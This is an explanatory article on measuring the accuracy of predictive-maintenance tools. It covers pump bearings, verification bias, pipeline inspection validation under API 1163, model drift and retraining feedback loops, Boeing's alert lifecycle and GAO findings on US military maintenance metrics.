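The company first defines a fault in terms a technician can measure, such as "a pit more than 2 mm across in either ring". "Worn bearing" is too vague, since every bearing that has run for a year is somewhat worn.

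Technicians should also record the size of each fault. According to *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026), the standard way to judge a bridge inspection method is to plot the probability of detection against the size of the damage. A curve like this for its pumps would show the company whether a tool misses only small pits or large ones too.

The company then sets the range of lead times that count. The minimum is the seven days it takes to get a new bearing. The range also needs a maximum, say 60 days, because every pump fails eventually and any alert would otherwise prove correct if the company waited long enough.

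The tool's version and threshold must stay fixed during the test. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the final score will mix results from two versions and won't measure the accuracy of either. If the company tries ten thresholds and reports the best result, the score will probably be too high, because some thresholds do well by luck. The supplier can test an improved version on the stored recordings later, as long as nobody used them to train it. Training on them would be another case of leakage.

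The tool then runs in shadow, meaning that it processes live data but its output doesn't affect routine maintenance. The software stores each result with the time and hides it from the maintenance crew. If technicians knew which pumps the tool had flagged, they might treat them differently, and the test would partly measure their reaction. One engineer outside the crew should see the alerts and have the power to stop a dangerous pump.

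The company also has to choose a check to compare the tool's results against. Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* describes data from workshop teardowns as the most direct way to check whether a monitoring system's analysis is correct. Whoever examines the pump should not know whether the tool flagged it. The examination has to follow soon after the reading, because a sound bearing may develop a pit within two months.

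Finally, the company needs to apply the reference check to the flagged pumps and to a random sample of the unflagged ones. Companies are most likely to skip the unflagged pumps, because opening a machine that seems healthy costs money and can damage it.

### Verification bias

Suppose the company opens only the 65 flagged pumps and finds 16 faulty and 49 healthy. Because every pump it opened had an alert, the tool appears to have flagged all the faulty pumps and all the healthy ones. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 100% instead of the true 80%, and its specificity appears to be 0% instead of the true 95%.

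This error is verification bias, which arises when mainly flagged items get the reference check. In medicine it is usually less extreme, because some patients with normal results get the reference check anyway. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer.

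If the researchers count only people who had a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly passes 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, against a tenth of those with normal scans. The correction weights each group by its sampling rate:

faults among flagged items = faults found × (all flagged ÷ flagged items checked)

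faults among unflagged items = faults found × (all unflagged ÷ unflagged items checked)

sensitivity = faults among flagged items ÷ faults in both groups together

For the scans, this gives 50 × 100/75, or about 67 cancers among people with abnormal results, and 5 × 400/40, or 50, among people with normal results. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same weighting for healthy people gives a specificity of 91%. The scan is therefore poor at finding cancer and good at ruling it out, the opposite of how it seemed before the correction.

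*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of correction in simulations of software that identifies patients from their health records. Across 162 scenarios, the uncorrected method overestimated sensitivity by 0.129 and underestimated specificity by 0.381, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling the negative results by a fixed plan and weighting them accordingly reduced the error in sensitivity to about 0.005.

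The correction depends on how the company chooses which unflagged pumps to check. In a further simulation, patients' chance of being checked depended on their true condition, and the corrected estimates were also biased. A similar bias would arise if inspectors picked unflagged pumps that were noisy or leaking, because they would find more faults than in a random sample and the weighting would multiply the excess. A list of random pump numbers avoids this, provided the inspectors can't swap a pump that is hard to inspect for an easier one.

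If a company has only old inspection records, it can try to estimate how likely each pump was to be inspected from its age, site and condition score, then give more weight to the inspected pumps that were less likely to be chosen. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) shows how to run several corrections in the programming language R. Most such methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced the choice of pumps, but records rarely include an inspector's hunch about a strange noise.

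### When 150 pumps have no faults

Suppose the company opens all 65 flagged pumps and a random 150 of the 935 unflagged ones. It finds the 16 faults among the flagged pumps and none among the 150 unflagged ones. The weighted estimate is therefore that the tool missed no faults, which would make its sensitivity 100%.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks. According to the rule of three, if a sample of n items contains no faults, the fault rate in the whole group is no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 150 pumps, the limit is 3/150, or 2%. That would be about 19 of the 935 pumps in the whole group, so the tool may have found only 16 of 35 faults, a sensitivity of 46%.

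The tool has actually missed four faults. A random sample of 150 has about a 50% chance of containing none of them, so the clean result is unsurprising, and a 38% chance of containing exactly one. Each sampled pump represents 935/150, or 6.2, pumps, so one fault in the sample would lower the estimated sensitivity to 72%, and two would lower it to 56%. No possible sample gives the true sensitivity of 80%. The title of the cancer-scan paper likewise describes statistical corrections as inadequate when there are few false negatives.

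A larger sample helps, as the table shows. The last column gives an exact calculation, which accounts for the sample covering a large part of the group and leaving fewer unchecked pumps that could have a fault.

| Unflagged pumps opened, none faulty | Highest likely fault rate | Missed faults at that rate | Lowest likely sensitivity | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 56 | 22% | 24% |
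| 150 | 2% | 19 | 46% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 9 | 63% | 70% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5 | 77% | 89% |

These limits treat the 16 faults among the flagged pumps as fixed, so they describe only how the tool did on this fleet on this occasion. Its performance next year will vary more than this range.

Specificity is far easier to measure. If none of the unflagged pumps is faulty, the tool correctly passed 935 of 984 healthy pumps, or 95.0%. If 19 of them are faulty, the figure is 94.9%. The company can also estimate precision fairly well, since 16 real faults in 65 alerts is consistent with a long-run rate of about 16% to 36%. The number of faults the tool misses is the least certain result, and it matters most to a company that wants to stop inspecting unflagged pumps.

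The company might try to save work by opening more of the pumps that scored just below the threshold. Suppose it opens the 100 unflagged pumps with the highest scores and a random 50 of the other 835. In the estimate of missed faults, each of the 100 then counts once and each of the 50 counts 16.7 times. This works well if most of the missed faults are in pumps that scored near the threshold. But if all 50 of the low-scoring pumps prove healthy, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of the 835 could still be faulty, or about 50 pumps. Any pump with a fault that the sensor can't detect at all would be in this low-scoring group.

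The company can also spread the tests over a year. Testing 50 random pumps a month adds up to 600 pumps and covers hot and cold weather and busy and quiet periods. At the true rate of one fault in 234 unflagged pumps, the company should expect to find two or three faults.

### When the reference check is wrong

Taking 150 pumps apart is expensive, so the company may prefer to have its inspector check them. The inspector finds 70% of faults and wrongly judges 2% of healthy pumps to be faulty. Both the missed faults and the false alarms affect the tool's measured accuracy.

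If the inspector finds no faults in the 150 pumps, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the rate of faults the inspector can find. Because the inspector finds only 70% of faults, the upper limit on the true rate is 2% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9%. The tool could then have missed up to 27 faults instead of 19, so its lowest likely sensitivity is 37% instead of 46%.

The inspector's false alarms distort the estimate more. At a rate of 2%, the inspector would wrongly report faults in about three healthy pumps in the sample. Each would count as 6.2 missed faults, so the tool would appear to have missed about 19 faults even if it had missed none. If the inspector visited all 1,000 pumps and the company accepted every verdict, the tool's measured sensitivity would be about 36%, less than half the true figure.

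The company can fix most of this cheaply by taking apart only the pumps that the inspector condemns. That would mean three or four teardowns in the sample instead of 150 and would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the faults that the inspector overlooked.

Faults that the inspector overlooks are a bigger problem when the tool missed them too. If the tool missed four faulty pumps and the inspector passed all four, the tool would appear to have found every fault. The reference check should therefore use a different physical method from the tool wherever possible.

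A tool's sensitivity and specificity can both look too high if technicians tear down the pumps it flags, which they are going to repair anyway, but take only a quick look at the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of this bias when positive results are checked with a better reference test than negative ones. In its example, a study of lung scans, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an X-ray examination of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later.

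For the pumps, errors in the quick look can make the tool appear better or worse than it is. If the quick look only misses faults, the tool appears to have missed 2.8 faults instead of four, and its sensitivity appears to be 85% instead of 80%. If the quick look also wrongly marks 2% of healthy pumps as faulty, these false alarms outnumber the faults it misses, and the tool appears much worse than it is.

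### Failures that repairs prevent

After the test, the company repairs all 65 flagged pumps. In the following weeks, four unflagged pumps break down and none of the repaired ones does. The tool had flagged 16 of the 20 pumps that would have failed without repairs, but nobody can work this out from the maintenance records alone, because the repairs hide which of the flagged pumps would have failed. A manager who counts only breakdowns would conclude that the tool predicted none of them, while a supplier who counts every repair as a prevented failure would claim that it predicted 65 out of 69.

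The simplest remedy is to examine the removed parts, which adds little cost because technicians have already taken them off. The result should be reliable if the examiner doesn't know about the alert and uses the company's earlier written definition of a fault. But a pit in a bearing shows only that damage had begun. The bearing might have failed the next week or run for another year, so a teardown can confirm a diagnosis but not a predicted failure date. The company could run some of the removed bearings on a test rig until they fail, though the load will differ from that in the pump.

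Shadow running avoids the problem because alerts don't lead to repairs. Some failures will still go unseen because technicians will replace some bad bearings during scheduled maintenance before they fail. The main drawback is the time it takes to observe enough failures. If the tool gives a timely alert for 16 of 20 failures, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, the company would need to see about 60 failures. Seeded faults can add to the number, but they don't fully replace natural wear.

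A company that can't wait that long could introduce the tool at its sites one after another, in random order, and compare breakdowns at sites that have it with those at sites that don't yet. Every site eventually gets the tool, which makes the plan easier to accept. The comparison also separates the tool's effect from events that affect all the sites at once, which Harris and Yellen's before-and-after comparison of truck repairs could not fully do.

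A staggered introduction measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including how staff respond to alerts, rather than the tool's accuracy. An accurate tool would show no benefit if technicians ignored it. The comparison also needs a fair number of sites, because pumps at one site share staff, water and weather.

A randomised trial assigns pumps at random either to maintenance based on the tool or to the old schedule. This gives the clearest evidence of benefit, but failures are usually too rare for a small trial. Suppose 5% of pumps break down each year and the company hopes to halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, it would need about 900 pumps in each group, almost twice as many as it has in total.

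The company could also choose at random which flagged pumps to repair and which to leave running. This would show directly how many flagged pumps fail if they aren't repaired. Since there is reason to think the pumps left running will fail, the test is acceptable only where a failure can't hurt anyone or damage much else, for example where a spare pump takes over automatically. Nobody should run it on an aircraft gearbox or a railway wheel bearing. The ordinary shutdown limits must stay in force, and somebody with no stake in the result should be able to end the test for any pump.

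Randomising extra work is safer than withholding repairs. A company can pick unflagged pumps at random for an additional inspection without making any pump less safe. It can also choose at random between repairing a pump at once and inspecting it first when it has no strong reason to prefer either. With the costs used earlier, the two options cost about the same when the pump's chance of failure is near 23%. Randomising the choice for low-risk pumps near that figure would cost almost nothing, although the results would apply only to pumps like them.

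### Scoring predictions of remaining life

Sensitivity and specificity don't measure the accuracy of tools that estimate how many days a part has left. The usual measure is the average error, but the tool with the smaller average error isn't always the better one. The table compares the estimates of two imaginary tools for a bearing that fails on day 100.

| Day | Days really left | Tool A's estimate | Tool B's estimate |
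|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| 80 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 15 |

The average error is 12 days for tool A and five for tool B. But tool A's large errors occur well before failure, while tool B still overestimates the remaining life by five days near the end. Suppose the planner orders a new bearing when the estimate falls to ten days. With tool A, the old bearing has about 11 days left, which is enough for the seven-day delivery. With tool B, it has five days left, so the new one arrives two days after the failure.

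A better test is whether the estimates stay within a set band as the failure approaches. If the band is 20% either side of the true remaining life, tool A enters it by day 80 and stays there. Tool B is inside the band on days 40 and 60 but outside it on days 80 and 90. The prognostic horizon is the time from when the estimates become good enough until the failure. For tool A, it is at least 20 days, which the company can compare with the time it needs to arrange a repair.

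The company should also score estimates that are too low separately from those that are too high, because a low estimate wastes some of the bearing's life, while a high one can lead to a breakdown. If a tool gives a range, the company should count how often the failure falls inside it. Ranges given with 80% confidence should contain about 80% of the failures.

Most pumps will not fail during a field test, and technicians will replace some bearings before they fail. If the tool predicts that a bearing will last 30 days and a technician replaces it after ten, nobody can say whether the prediction was right. If the tool predicts five days and the bearing is still running after ten, the estimate was at least five days too low. The company has to keep these partial results, because a score based only on pumps that failed would leave out every healthy pump that the tool expected to fail within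 days.

A measure of accuracy in the field should also count bearings rather than daily estimates. For aircraft engines, Rajamani refers readers to AIR7999, a 2020 document from the standards body SAE International on diagnostic and prognostic measures.

### Digging up pipelines

Oil and gas companies face the same sampling problem with buried pipes. They check for corrosion and cracks with in-line inspection tools, which usually travel through the pipe with the oil or gas. Some tools magnetise the steel and measure the magnetic field that leaks out where metal is missing, while others use ultrasound. The inspection company gives the operator a list of defects with their positions and estimated depths, and the operator digs up the pipe at some of these positions to measure the real depths.

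To score a tool's results, operators plot each depth it reported against the depth measured in the trench, as Harper, McMahan and colleagues explain in *Engineering Statistical Analysis and Visualization of Excavated Oil and Gas Pipeline Anomaly*. A perfect tool would put every point on a diagonal line. Inspection companies most commonly promise that the tool's depth will differ from the actual depth by no more than 10% of the pipe's wall thickness, 80% of the time. The 10% is the tolerance and the 80% is the certainty. In one example, the tool put a defect at 70% of the wall thickness and the direct measurement was 58%, so the 12-point difference was out of tolerance.

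*In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (2021), the third and current edition of American Petroleum Institute (API) Standard 1163, makes inspection companies responsible for stating what their tools can do and pipeline operators responsible for confirming the results. *API 1163 3rd Edition*, a guide from the pipeline software company Irth Solutions, explains that operators must now take two separate steps. Verification confirms that the inspection went to plan, and validation checks that its results are accurate.

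Validation has three levels. At Level 1, operators compare the new results with records and with earlier excavations, earlier inspections or a validated inspection of a similar pipeline. They can use this level if the defects pose little risk, if there are too few defects for a statistical sample, or if they know the inspection system well. At Level 2, they calculate what share of the tool's depth readings was within tolerance and how uncertain that share is. At Level 3, they also estimate the tool's actual tolerance and whether it tends to read too deep or too shallow. Guidance from the Pipeline Research Council International, an industry body, sets a minimum of six measured defects for Level 2 and ten for Level 3.

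The third edition changed the statistical test, and the change matters most for small samples. Under the second edition, as Harper and colleagues describe it, the operator calculates an upper 95% confidence limit for the share of defects within tolerance. The tool passes if that limit is at least as high as the promised certainty. A poor tool is therefore more likely to pass when the operator digs up fewer defects. For example, if the promised certainty is 80% and six of ten defects are within tolerance, the upper limit is 81% and the tool passes. With 60 of 100 within tolerance, the upper limit is 68% and the tool fails.

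The third edition uses both ends of the interval and has up to four possible outcomes instead of two. A two-sided 95% interval for six out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%, so ten excavations leave the tool's accuracy very uncertain. In July 2026, eCFR's *What documents are incorporated by reference partly or wholly in this part?* still listed the second edition, from 2013, in the US federal rules for gas pipelines.

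#### Which defects operators dig up

Operators choose where to dig based on how serious the defects appear, not at random. In *Verification of Features Identified by In Line Inspection* (2019), the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) tells its members to start with defects that may make the pipe unsafe at its operating pressure. Typical depth limits for field checks are 20% of the wall thickness for general corrosion and 50% for pits. If no defect reaches the operator's limits, UKOPA says it "may be advisable" to dig up a sample of the smaller ones.

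This makes sense for safety, since the worst defects need repair first, but as a test of the tool it has the same weakness as opening only the flagged pumps. Skow and Nessim point out in *Calculating Probability of Detection Using Excavation Data* (2012) that operators find a defect the tool missed during an excavation only if it is near one the tool reported. Their model assumes that missed defects can occur anywhere along the inspected pipe, and it combines the excavation results with the inspection company's own claim about how well the tool detects defects.

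A few excavations give only a rough estimate of how many defects a tool missed, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose they expose 500 metres of a 100-kilometre pipeline and reveal two missed defects. The same rate along the whole line would mean 400 missed defects, but an estimate based on only two is so uncertain that the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. The estimate could also be too high if the excavations were near known defects, because corrosion tends to occur in clusters and the pipe there is probably in worse condition than the rest.

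#### What 81,497 excavated defects showed

Irth Solutions' *State of Integrity at PPIM 2025* (2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 81,497 defects with both a predicted and a field-measured depth. Most were external corrosion, and 77% came from standard-resolution magnetic tools. With a tolerance of 20%, twice the usual one, the best inspection company's predictions were within tolerance 96.1% of the time and the worst company's 54.5%. According to Irth's guide to the API standard, only one of 21 companies met the common promise of 10% tolerance and 80% certainty.

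The tools may be somewhat better than that result indicates. An operator who digs up the defects reported as deepest will tend to pick ones whose depth the tool overestimated, so the errors at those sites will be larger than average. Irth Solutions also sells software for this kind of analysis and has an interest in showing that operators need it. But the figures cover only defects with a predicted depth, so they don't count the ones the tools missed.

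The tools' measured performance fell between 2020 and 2024, and Irth Solutions does not know why. One possible reason is that laser scanners have been replacing hand-held gauges in the trenches. More accurate field measurements could change the tools' scores even if the tools stayed the same. Operators may also have been digging up defects that are harder to size. The firm has since expanded its data to more than 100,000 defects in *State of ILI Performance* (2026).

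#### Errors in the trench

A poor field measurement can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Under the API method, a defect passes if the tool's depth reading and the field measurement differ by no more than their combined tolerance. If each has a tolerance of 10% and their errors are independent, the combined tolerance is about 14%. ROSEN, a pipeline inspection company, notes that a less certain field measurement therefore makes the tool more likely to pass.

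The opposite happened in a case that MISTRAS Group, another inspection company, describes from its own work. A magnetic tool reported several areas of internal corrosion, but technicians who examined the pipe could not confirm some of them and assumed these were false alarms. MISTRAS asked for the pipe, got the same signals in a second test, and then cleaned the outside, where it found corrosion 50% deep that the technicians had missed.

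Cracks are harder to measure than corrosion. *Track Record of In-Line Inspection as a Means of ERW Seam Integrity* (Kiefner, Kolovich and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 13 inspections of welded seams along 741 miles of pipeline. In two cases, the field measurements showed deeper cracks than the tool had reported. In three others, the tool's depths were often twice those measured in the field. Nobody could tell which was right without cutting the pipe open. The researchers concluded that ordinary field measurements of cracks are unreliable unless technicians have first proved their method in blind tests on samples.

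Comparing the pipe's strength as calculated from tool and field measurements is also useful, because strength determines whether the pipe needs repair. Skow's *ILI Crack Tool Performance Evaluation*, which collected data on 50,746 crack features from 80 inspections, found that tool and field measurements agreed better on the strength of the pipe than on the length or depth of the crack. One reason, according to *In line inspection tool performance evaluation using field excavation data* (2014), is that the shallow ends of a crack add to the length a technician measures at the surface but hardly affect the pressure at which the pipe bursts. For 83% of the data, the remaining strength calculated from the tool's readings was within 10% of the figure from detailed field profiles.

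Pipeline operators can check the whole pipe, including the parts where the tool reported nothing, with a hydrostatic test. They fill the pipe with water and raise the pressure above the normal operating level, so that dangerous defects fail while there is no oil or gas inside. In one case that Kiefner and colleagues reviewed, two defects that the tool had not reported failed in such a test, and both were probably large enough for it to detect. A pipe that survives may contain smaller cracks that will grow, so the result holds only for a limited time.

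## Checks that continue after a tool is adopted

A field test measures a tool's accuracy on the pumps, sensors and software the company had at the time. All of these change later, and the tool can become less accurate, a problem engineers call drift.

### Why accuracy changes

*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) lists the usual causes in industrial processes as new equipment, different operating conditions, and sensors that fail or are added or removed. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that software and hardware updates cause the same problem for models that predict computer failures. Repairs matter too, because if a manufacturer redesigns the part that failed most often, the remaining faults may be ones that the tool had few chances to learn.

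*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in a model's inputs from a change in what those inputs mean. If the company runs its pumps harder in summer, more readings come from high loads, but a given reading at a given load means the same as before. The tool should stay accurate if its training data included enough high-load readings.

Suppose instead that the company replaces its eight-ball bearings with similar nine-ball ones. The balls would then strike a pit in the outer ring about 120 times a second instead of 108. The lack of a peak near 108 Hz would no longer suggest that the outer ring is sound, so a tool that checks only that frequency would pass a damaged bearing.

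A loose accelerometer also changes the readings, although nothing has happened to the pump. The company should fix the sensor, because retraining the tool on its readings would make the tool treat them as normal. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that software that monitors only the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted data from a real change in what the readings mean.

The company can spot a change in inputs within days by comparing new readings with those from the field test. A change in what the readings mean takes longer to find, because someone has to open pumps and see which of the tool's predictions were wrong.

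Falling precision isn't always a sign of drift, because precision also falls when better maintenance leaves fewer failing pumps.

### The life of an alert at Boeing

Boeing manages thousands of aircraft alerts, each meant to detect a particular problem. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025) describe how the company's engineers think an alert should develop, from first request to retirement.

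Two measures are tracked after a tool is adopted. The alert rate is the number of alerts per flight across the fleet, and the utilisation rate is the number of alerts per flight that operators act on. If 10,000 flights produce 20 alerts and operators act on 12, the alert rate is 2 per 1,000 flights and the utilisation rate is 1.2 per 1,000 flights.

| Stage | What happens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
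| Start | Engineers study the fault, set minimum performance and try the alert on live data | Whether the people who will receive it can use it |
| Burn-in | Operators get the alert but may not act on it yet | Alert rate against the expected rate |
| Optimisation | Operators begin to act and send feedback | Lead time, computing needs, utilisation |
| Steady state | Utilisation has levelled off | How well the alert prevents the fault |
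| Stagnation | Alert rate or utilisation falls well below its steady level | Whether the alert is obsolete |
| Retirement | A review board withdraws the alert | Whether the reasons are on record |

The burn-in should last longer for rarer faults, since a few months without incident provide little evidence of how well an alert works for a fault that happens twice a year. Boeing's reasons for retiring an alert include poor performance after this period, a redesigned part and better monitoring software on the aircraft. Sindewald and colleagues argue that keeping obsolete alerts tires operators and makes them distrust the others. United Airlines has a similar process. Slides from the PHM Society's *Predictive Maintenance In Aviation Panel* (2023) show a committee with separate criteria for starting, deploying and archiving an alert, and a review in which users can reject the alert.

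Boeing's worked example is a valve on the 737 MAX that controls cooling air, helping to keep hot air drawn from the engine below 390°F. Maintenance messages about the valve became a leading cause of schedule interruptions across the worldwide fleet. The supplier traced most of the failures to a tearing seal.

The first alert used full-flight recordings to detect the start of a tear, but these took one or two days to reach the ground and be processed. Boeing then built a version that runs on the aircraft and warns in real time. A third version, for operators without that option, was still in development in 2025.

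Meanwhile the supplier modified the valve, which greatly reduced failures and made all three versions of the alert obsolete on modified valves. Boeing has been switching off the alerts for operators that report making the change, but many valves need it and the process has already taken years. During that time the fleet's alert rate will fall even if the alert works as well as before on unmodified valves. To distinguish this decline from drift, someone has to know which engines have the modified valve.

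Operators now want an alert for the modified valve, whose failure modes are less clear. Boeing expects this alert to depend on motor current measurements that the aircraft doesn't yet transmit, so it will be a new alert with its own burn-in and testing. Sindewald and colleagues don't report how many failures any version of the alert caught or missed.

### Acceptance is not accuracy

Checking thousands of alerts against workshop findings takes a lot of work, so Sindewald and colleagues propose an easier first screen. They assume that an alert works well if users usually accept it and complete the work, and badly if users often reject it or let it expire. Engineers then calculate precision and sensitivity only for the alerts that do worst on this screen, after allowing for problems such as missing data or a shortage of parts.

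The invented figures below show what this screen could miss.

| Alert | Raised | Accepted | Real faults among those raised | Faults never flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 100 | 90 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 86% |
| Pump | 20 | 19 | 18 | 42 | 90% | 30% |
| Fan | 50 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 80% | 89% |

The fan alert has the lowest acceptance rate, so engineers would examine it first and find it is the best of the three. They might never examine the valve alert, which users trust even though 70% of its warnings are wrong, or the pump alert, which misses most faults. Measures based on how people respond to alerts cannot count faults that triggered no alert.

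An acceptance screen would also have marked down the truck tool that Harris and Yellen studied, although it appears to have saved money.

Acceptance is still useful for finding alerts that people ignore. The screen would be safer if engineers also examined a random sample of the widely accepted alerts each year and checked every unexpected failure against the alerts that should have predicted it.

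### When findings retrain the tool

Companies can retrain a tool on technicians' findings, but this also trains it on the technicians' mistakes. Suppose the tool correctly flags a bearing with a small pit, but the technician finds nothing and dismisses the alert. The software stores the recording as healthy. After retraining, the tool may stop flagging similar bearings, and then nobody inspects them or discovers the mistake.

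In the earlier example, the inspector would dismiss about 53 of the 65 flagged pumps. About five of the dismissed pumps would be failing, so nearly one in ten of the "false alarms" in the new training data would be real faults.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies feedback to software that finds defects in product photographs. The software compares small patches of each photograph with a stored collection of normal patches. When a reviewer marks a flagged photograph as normal, the software adds patches from it to the collection. A single wrong label could add as many as 784 patches from a defective product. That is a few per cent of a large collection, but ten times the size of the smallest one tested, which had 78 patches.

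In the experiments, the simulated reviewer was always right, but the simplest form of correction still made the software significantly worse on four of 15 kinds of product and material. In those cases, its accuracy on the reviewed photographs rose, partly because it had stored copies of them, so anyone tracking only those photographs would have thought the software was improving. The decline showed up only on photographs that the researchers had kept out of the corrections. Adding only patches that differed enough from the stored ones removed the harm for three of the four.

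In a further test on toothbrushes, all of the improvement came from correcting false alarms rather than missed defects. This may be specific to that kind of software. But maintenance feedback also contains many reports of false alarms and few of missed faults, because technicians mostly examine flagged machines. Retraining on those reports alone will tend to make a tool raise fewer alarms.

Accurate records can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose technicians replace the bearings in every pump that vibrates strongly, and none of those pumps fails. A new model trained on the earlier vibration readings and the later outcomes would rate strong vibration as harmless. Technicians would then leave the vibrating pumps alone, the pumps would fail, and the next model would rate vibration as dangerous again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues,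 2020) proves that repeated updates of this kind can make predictions swing between two values.

The opposite can happen when a prediction leads people to give up. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors withhold life support from patients whom a model predicts will die. More of those patients die, and retraining makes the model predict even higher risks of death. Likewise, if technicians stop greasing pumps that the tool predicts will fail, the pumps will fail and the prediction will seem to have been correct.

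Several precautions help:

- Technicians record "no fault found" separately from "healthy", and the first kind stays out of the training data until a second person reviews it or someone opens the pump.
- The labels come from the condition of the removed part, not from whether the pump failed.
- The company keeps a set of recordings with confirmed faults that nobody may use for training. A new version goes live only if it does at least as well on them as the old one, and the old one stays available.

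The held-out set needs new cases whenever the company fits new parts, or it will test the tool on machines that no longer exist.

### A checking schedule

It isn't obvious how often to retrain a model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that was never retrained averaged 0.875 over six years, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892.

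Retraining a model only when software detects drift saves work, but the software can miss a change. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this approach on forecasts of computing capacity. The detector missed a large change in one dataset, possibly because of a period of inactivity. For some datasets, the model needed retraining at fixed intervals.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy on 13 streams of data. It retrained the model only if there was drift, enough checked results and a measured loss of accuracy. Otherwise it alerted a person. It went back to the old model if the new one did worse in a trial. The policy had no overall advantage. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial and the option to go back improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. But their scoring weighted every error equally, which suits pumps with spares better than pumps whose failure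 could hurt someone.

For the pump company, a reasonable schedule might be:

| When | What to review | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Silent sensors, number of alerts, overdue alerts, breakdowns | An unusual number of alerts, or a serious failure in a pump the tool had passed |
| Quarterly | 150 random unflagged pumps, seeded faults, a sample of dismissed alerts | Three or more faults among the 150 pumps, or a clear drop on seeded faults |
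| After a change | Any new bearing type, sensor, operating speed or software version | The change itself, for the pumps it affects |
| Yearly | All 600 unflagged pumps opened that year, and alerts due for retirement | Six or more faults among the 600 |

Suppose the tool normally raises 12 new alerts a week. If alerts are independent, a week with fewer than four or more than 22 would occur by chance about once in four years, so a drop that large is as worth investigating as a rise.

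The quarterly sample is a weak test. If the tool still finds 80% of faults, three or more faults will turn up in the sample by chance in about 1 in 40 quarters. If its sensitivity has halved to 40%, this will happen in only about 3 in 10 quarters. The yearly total is a better test, because it will be six or more in about 3 in 4 years at the lower sensitivity and 1 in 20 years at the original one. A dangerous loss of accuracy could still go unnoticed for months, so the company also needs seeded faults and a retest after every change.

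The sample of unflagged pumps is also useful because repairs distort most other measures. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a medical model whose accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low, because treatment had prevented the predicted outcomes. The figure for unflagged patients stayed correct, as long as the model affected treatment only through its alerts.

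The company should return to full manual inspection of a group of pumps if a retest shows that the tool's sensitivity is below the level that justified cutting inspections, if many of the group's sensors are sending no data, or if nobody can explain why the tool missed a serious fault. It should set these limits in advance, so that nobody has to argue for the return under pressure. A full round takes 20 weeks, so the inspector should start with the pumps whose failure would do the most harm. The company can return to full inspection only if it has kept its inspectors.

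In shipping, outside bodies called classification societies, which survey ships against technical rules, also check the monitoring. *Condition Monitoring and Condition Based Maintenance* (2018), from their international association, IACS, provides for one survey when the monitoring is installed, another when it comes into use, and an audit every year. An audit can show that a crew follows its procedures, but not how many faults the monitoring misses.

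### Whether the US military measures its results

Department of Defense guidance requires the US military services to monitor what predictive maintenance achieves. The 2022 GAO audit found that even the Navy, the only service with specific measures for this, had no repeatable plan for evaluation.

The other services relied on examples. The Army reported avoiding $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years, but its aviation officials said they lacked the metric and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months, but its officials said they were not tracking metrics effectively. The Air Force had only proposed metrics.

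The Navy measured how much of its maintenance was reactive, preventive or predictive. For the F/A-18 fighter, it aimed to cut the reactive share from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. The Navy could meet this target without preventing any breakdowns. If 40 of 100 jobs are reactive, adding 100 predictive jobs lowers the reactive share to 20%.

Eight of GAO's 16 recommendations concerned metrics and monitoring. So far GAO has closed only the two addressed to the Navy. The Navy now also tracks unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the time between failures. Doing more predictive maintenance jobs would not by itself improve either measure. In April 2025 the Navy issued guidance for reporting its metrics every year.

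The Army has said it may develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force expected to finish its own by December 2025, and the Marine Corps was waiting for pilot studies due to end in 2024. None of the three had sent GAO an update by January 2026.

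## Aircraft: when monitoring may replace a scheduled inspection

The pump company can drop an inspection as soon as its managers trust the tool, but an airline can't, because aviation authorities approve the inspections that keep each type of aircraft fit to fly. Adding monitoring while keeping those inspections is much easier. According to Rajamani, most monitoring on commercial aircraft has no effect on safety, so companies could introduce it for its economic benefits without worrying much about regulation.

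### Maintenance credit

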